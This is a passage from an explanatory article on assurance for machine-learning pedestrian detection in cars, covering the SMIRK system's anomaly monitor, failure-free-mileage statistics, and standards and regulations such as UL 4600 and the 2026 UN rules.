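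The written requirement for the last row is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one frame. The test allowed exceptions in 3% of sequences instead of 1%. With the monitor, SMIRK meets the test's limit but not the written one, although Borg and colleagues conclude that it satisfies all the requirements.

The team also tested the complete system in 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, then repeated them with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25 scenarios, where they started only 15 or 20 metres away.

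### When the monitor rejects a person

The monitor reduced false detections but increased missed pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the number of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92%) were images of the construction worker, according to the published breakdown by type of pedestrian.

Each of the three figures appears in about the same number of images, so the monitor rejected the worker in roughly 8% of his images within 50 metres. This rate exceeds the 7% limit, but the average over the three figures is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for the child, whom the system missed in 0.81% of images, but not for the worker.

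The simulated drives would probably not have revealed the problem. The worker appeared in four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios and in their four repeats. If SMIRK failed to brake for him 8% of the time, the chance of eight successes in a row would still be

0.92⁸ ≈ 51%

Once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK also continues to ignore it, whatever later frames show. The developers could justify this rule because their ODD never contains more than one object. They switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 metres from the car because it was too unreliable at that range.

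An alarm in SMIRK prevents braking and leaves the driver in control, whereas an alarm in the taxiing aircraft triggered the brakes. The 2021 plan was to ask the driver to take over when an image looked highly anomalous. The published version runs in the background and has no driver display, so the driver gets no warning.

### What happens outside the tested conditions

The monitor runs only after the detector has found a pedestrian, so if fog causes the detector to miss someone, the monitor has nothing to check. The developers first gave the monitor's autoencoder the whole camera image, which showed promise for detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But a cone or a cube changed so little of the whole image that the autoencoder could not reject it reliably. They therefore changed the input to the area around the detected object, which meant the monitor could no longer check the weather.

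The table traces four changes through the published design.

| New condition | Detector | Monitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or darkness hides a pedestrian | Finds nobody | Does not run | No braking and no warning |
| A pedestrian wears unfamiliar clothes | Finds the person | May reject the image | Possibly no braking |
| The detector mistakes an animal for a pedestrian | Reports a pedestrian | Rejects the image if it looks unfamiliar enough | Ghost braking if the monitor fails |
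| Snow covers the road, but the pedestrian is clearly visible | May find the person | May accept the image | Braking too late |

Hawkins and colleagues address the first case directly in AMLAS, which requires developers to monitor the key assumptions during operation and to plan for violations. In their example, a car whose pedestrian detector works only in daylight measures the light level and hands control back to a driver when it gets too dark. SMIRK's ODD also requires daylight, but no component in its published design checks for it. The SMIRK team has an automatic test of image colours that would detect photographs taken at night, but they apply it to new data during development, not to images in the car.

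The deployment-stage claim that SMIRK remains safe during operation therefore depends almost entirely on the autoencoder, whose only non-pedestrian test objects were geometric shapes. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator severely limits such negative examples, because a scene contains only what someone adds to it. Real roads contain dogs, bins, posters of people and many other things. The simulated radar has a similar weakness, since it gives all pedestrians one signature and all the shapes a second one.

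The safety case contains no evidence on whether SMIRK would work at dusk. Its top claim covers only the ODD, so it can remain true while offering no assurance to a driver who has left the ODD without noticing.

### How much failure-free driving proves

A real car can supply evidence that a simulator can't, namely the miles it has driven without a failure. Suppose a car fails with probability p on each mile, independently of the others. The chance of n miles without a failure is

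(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If p is high, a long failure-free record is improbable. To find the highest value of p that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 failure-free miles, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 1,000 miles.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied this kind of calculation to deaths on American roads. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, a company needs

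3.00 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. Commercial fleets have since made such distances practical. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars covered in 2025, it would take about two years and eight months.

The calculation assumes that future miles resemble past ones. Suppose 1% of the 275 million miles were driven in heavy rain, and the company now expands to a city where 20% of miles are. Applying the 3/n rule separately to each condition gives the following limits, in deaths per 100 million miles.

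| Condition | Failure-free miles | Upper limit | Share of miles in the new city | Contribution to the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 2.75 million | 109 | 20% | 21.8 |
| Everything else | 272.25 million | 1.10 | 80% | 0.88 |

The new overall limit is 22.7 deaths per 100 million miles, about 21 times the old one, although nobody has died. The car may be as safe in rain as in dry weather, but 2.75 million miles are too few to show it.

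Each of the two limits holds with 95% confidence, so by the Bonferroni rule both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Using 97.5% for each would restore the overall 95% and raise the new limit to about 26 times the old one. Separate limits are also pessimistic because they combine the worst case for both conditions. They would double the overall limit even for the original city.

A joint calculation avoids both problems. With failure rates p₁ in rain and p₂ elsewhere, the record is compatible at 95% confidence with any rates for which

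2.75 million × p₁ + 272.25 million × p₂ ≤ 3

In the worst case for the new city, all the remaining risk is in the rain, so p₁ is 109 deaths per 100 million miles and p₂ is zero. The overall limit is 0.2 × 109 = 21.8 deaths per 100 million miles, exactly 20 times the original. This factor is the importance weight of a rainy mile, 20% divided by 1%. To return to the old limit, the company would need 55 million failure-free miles in heavy rain instead of 2.75 million. If the new city also had snow and the fleet had never driven in any, the record would set no limit on the failure rate in snow.

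*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, agrees with Koopman that the assumption of unchanged conditions is normally wrong. It argues that calculations based on this assumption are still useful, because if even under such a favourable assumption a safety claim needs more miles than a company has driven, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

The author also argues that no company starts from complete ignorance, so the question should be how much the driving adds to the confidence it already had. Suppose a company's design reviews and tests justify 90% confidence that its car is ten times safer than a human driver, with a 10% chance that it is ten times more dangerous. After 27.5 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule reduces that 10% to about 0.6%. That distance is a tenth of Kalra and Paddock's, but the result depends heavily on the initial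 90%. If that figure came from tests in dry weather, rain weakens both the figure and the evidence from the miles driven.

### What standards and laws require

Standards bodies and lawmakers have responded to these problems in five main documents. Only some of them are binding, and they cover different vehicles.

| Document | Status | Does it apply to vehicles? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | Yes, including driver assistance |
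| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification, published in 2024 | Yes, for AI components |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | Yes, for vehicles that drive without a human |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Yes, where countries apply them, for vehicles that perform the whole driving task |
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Only indirectly |

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera system that cannot recognize a pedestrian in fog. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. Under ISO 21448, developers test known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The SMIRK team used this process to derive its system requirements before applying AMLAS to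 the learned component.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification from the International Organization for Standardization, adds guidance specific to AI. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, one risk it addresses is poor performance in scenarios missing from the training data. They propose turning its general guidance into measurable dataset requirements, each traceable to a safety requirement. For SMIRK, a dataset requirement might set a minimum number of images of people in work clothes.

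UL 4600, from the American standards organization UL, requires a safety case for the complete autonomous product. It also calls for developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken during operation to show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a company that assumed heavy rain during 1% of driving could track the actual share and review the safety case if it exceeds 1%.

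The UN rules make a safety case part of vehicle regulation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the rules rely on these duties more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft set no single performance figure.

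This approach suits dataset shift because no fixed list of tests can include every new condition. But it leaves much to the assessor's judgement, and SMIRK shows that an average can easily hide a weakness, even in a carefully documented safety case.

The UN rules come in two texts, for countries with different vehicle approval systems. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026 as the expected date of entry into force, but the text meant for countries such as the United States takes effect only through national law. The rules would not cover SMIRK or Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which leave a human driver responsible. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning and cautioned against treating them as "definitive validation"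 of the technology.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetimes. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not impose this duty directly on carmakers, because vehicles have their own EU approval laws. When the European Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take into account certain requirements the Act sets for high-risk systems. These include data quality, robustness and human oversight, but not monitoring after sale, which is in a different chapter. EU monitoring duties for automated vehicles therefore have to come from vehicle law. Aviation has separate guidance that also emphasises monitoring.

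### Whether monitoring can keep a safety case valid

The UN rules and UL 4600 both rely on evidence that developers collect after release. Hodge and colleagues explain that a safety case needs this evidence because an autonomous system's surroundings change during its lifetime. The case must therefore show both that the developers built the system properly and that it will stay safe. The system should log any violation of its requirements, since a violation can invalidate the case. Developers need an immediate response to each alert and a plan for assessing what it means and correcting the problem.

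*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed design for doing this. Several different neural networks interpret the same surroundings in parallel. A function monitor compares their outputs, and a voting mechanism excludes any network that deviates too far. An anomaly monitor checks the scene for objects absent from the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program without machine learning. This program groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

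If a problem is too serious for these measures, the car can make an emergency stop or transfer control to a remote operator. Each alarm also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the networks. Aslam and colleagues argue that collecting relevant data in this way is more practical than testing everything in advance. They cite an estimate that validating a function such as motorway driving could take 6.62 billion kilometres.

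Large companies already collect data on a comparable scale. Abbaspour and colleagues report that by early 2026 Tesla had gathered over 9 billion miles of supervised driving data. Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in a record of over 100 million autonomous miles, then trains further on those cases in simulation. A fleet that size can collect rainy miles quickly, so it may fill a gap like the one in the rain example within months. But the cars have to drive in the rain first, and until the gap is filled, another safeguard is needed, such as a trained driver or a limit on operations.

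The optimistic view has two weaknesses. First, a monitor can also fail. Suppose each of three networks misses one pedestrian in 20. If they fail independently, all three miss the same person once in 8,000 cases. Now suppose that 2% of pedestrians wear clothes that appear in none of the training sets, and all three networks miss them. The function monitor doesn't flag these misses because the networks agree. The joint failure rate is then at least one in 50, which is 160 times the rate if they failed independently.

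The whole safety case then depends on the anomaly monitor, which needs its own evidence. By the same 3/n rule, developers must test the monitor on about 300 independent perception failures, and it must catch every one, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. As with the taxiing aircraft, the failures used as evidence must also resemble those that occur in later use.

The backup program measures only geometry, so unfamiliar clothing does not affect it. But fog can also scatter lidar light, and several people standing close together may form a cluster that doesn't fit a cylinder. The developers still have to test the program, its size limits and the switch between the two systems.

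A check on a stated condition is usually easier to justify than a general detector of unfamiliar images. Engineers can measure a light sensor's accuracy across its whole range, and they know in advance which reading should make the car hand over control. Such checks can't detect an unfamiliar pedestrian, but they would close one of the gaps in SMIRK's argument with little effort. It would make sense to install them first and to claim less for the learned monitor.

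The second weakness is that a safety record may not fully apply after a software update. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and the company then changes the software. Engineers replay the recordings and find that the new version would have acted differently on 2% of the miles. The old record arguably still counts for the other 98%, but for the 2% it shows only that the old behaviour was safe.

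To restore the original limit, the company needs 5.5 million failure-free miles in situations where the new version acts differently. The fleet would have to drive another 275 million miles in ordinary traffic to accumulate them, and the company would probably have released several more updates by then. Simulation and test tracks can produce such situations much faster if they are realistic enough.

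The replay may also miss changes, because the new software's actions can lead to situations that the old software never produced. A change in one component can make an unchanged component fail, as in Waymo's school-bus recall.

Regulators have not settled how large a change must be before it requires new evidence. The group drafting the UN rules lists "system updates and thresholds" among its topics in a working document from May (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). AMLAS applies its deployment stage to later updates as well as the first release. Borg and colleagues leave open how developers could reuse evidence for a new version or a larger ODD, and offer SMIRK as a platform for studying this.

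The obvious way to make SMIRK's monitor accept the construction worker is to add his images to the autoencoder's training data. The pedestrian detector would stay the same, so its results without the monitor would remain valid. But even this small correction would require the team to choose a new rejection threshold and repeat every test that includes the monitor, because an autoencoder that accepts more kinds of people may also accept more objects. The worker could also no longer serve as an unfamiliar pedestrian in the verification data. With all eight human figures in use, the team would have to create a ninth to test whether the monitor accepts unfamiliar people.
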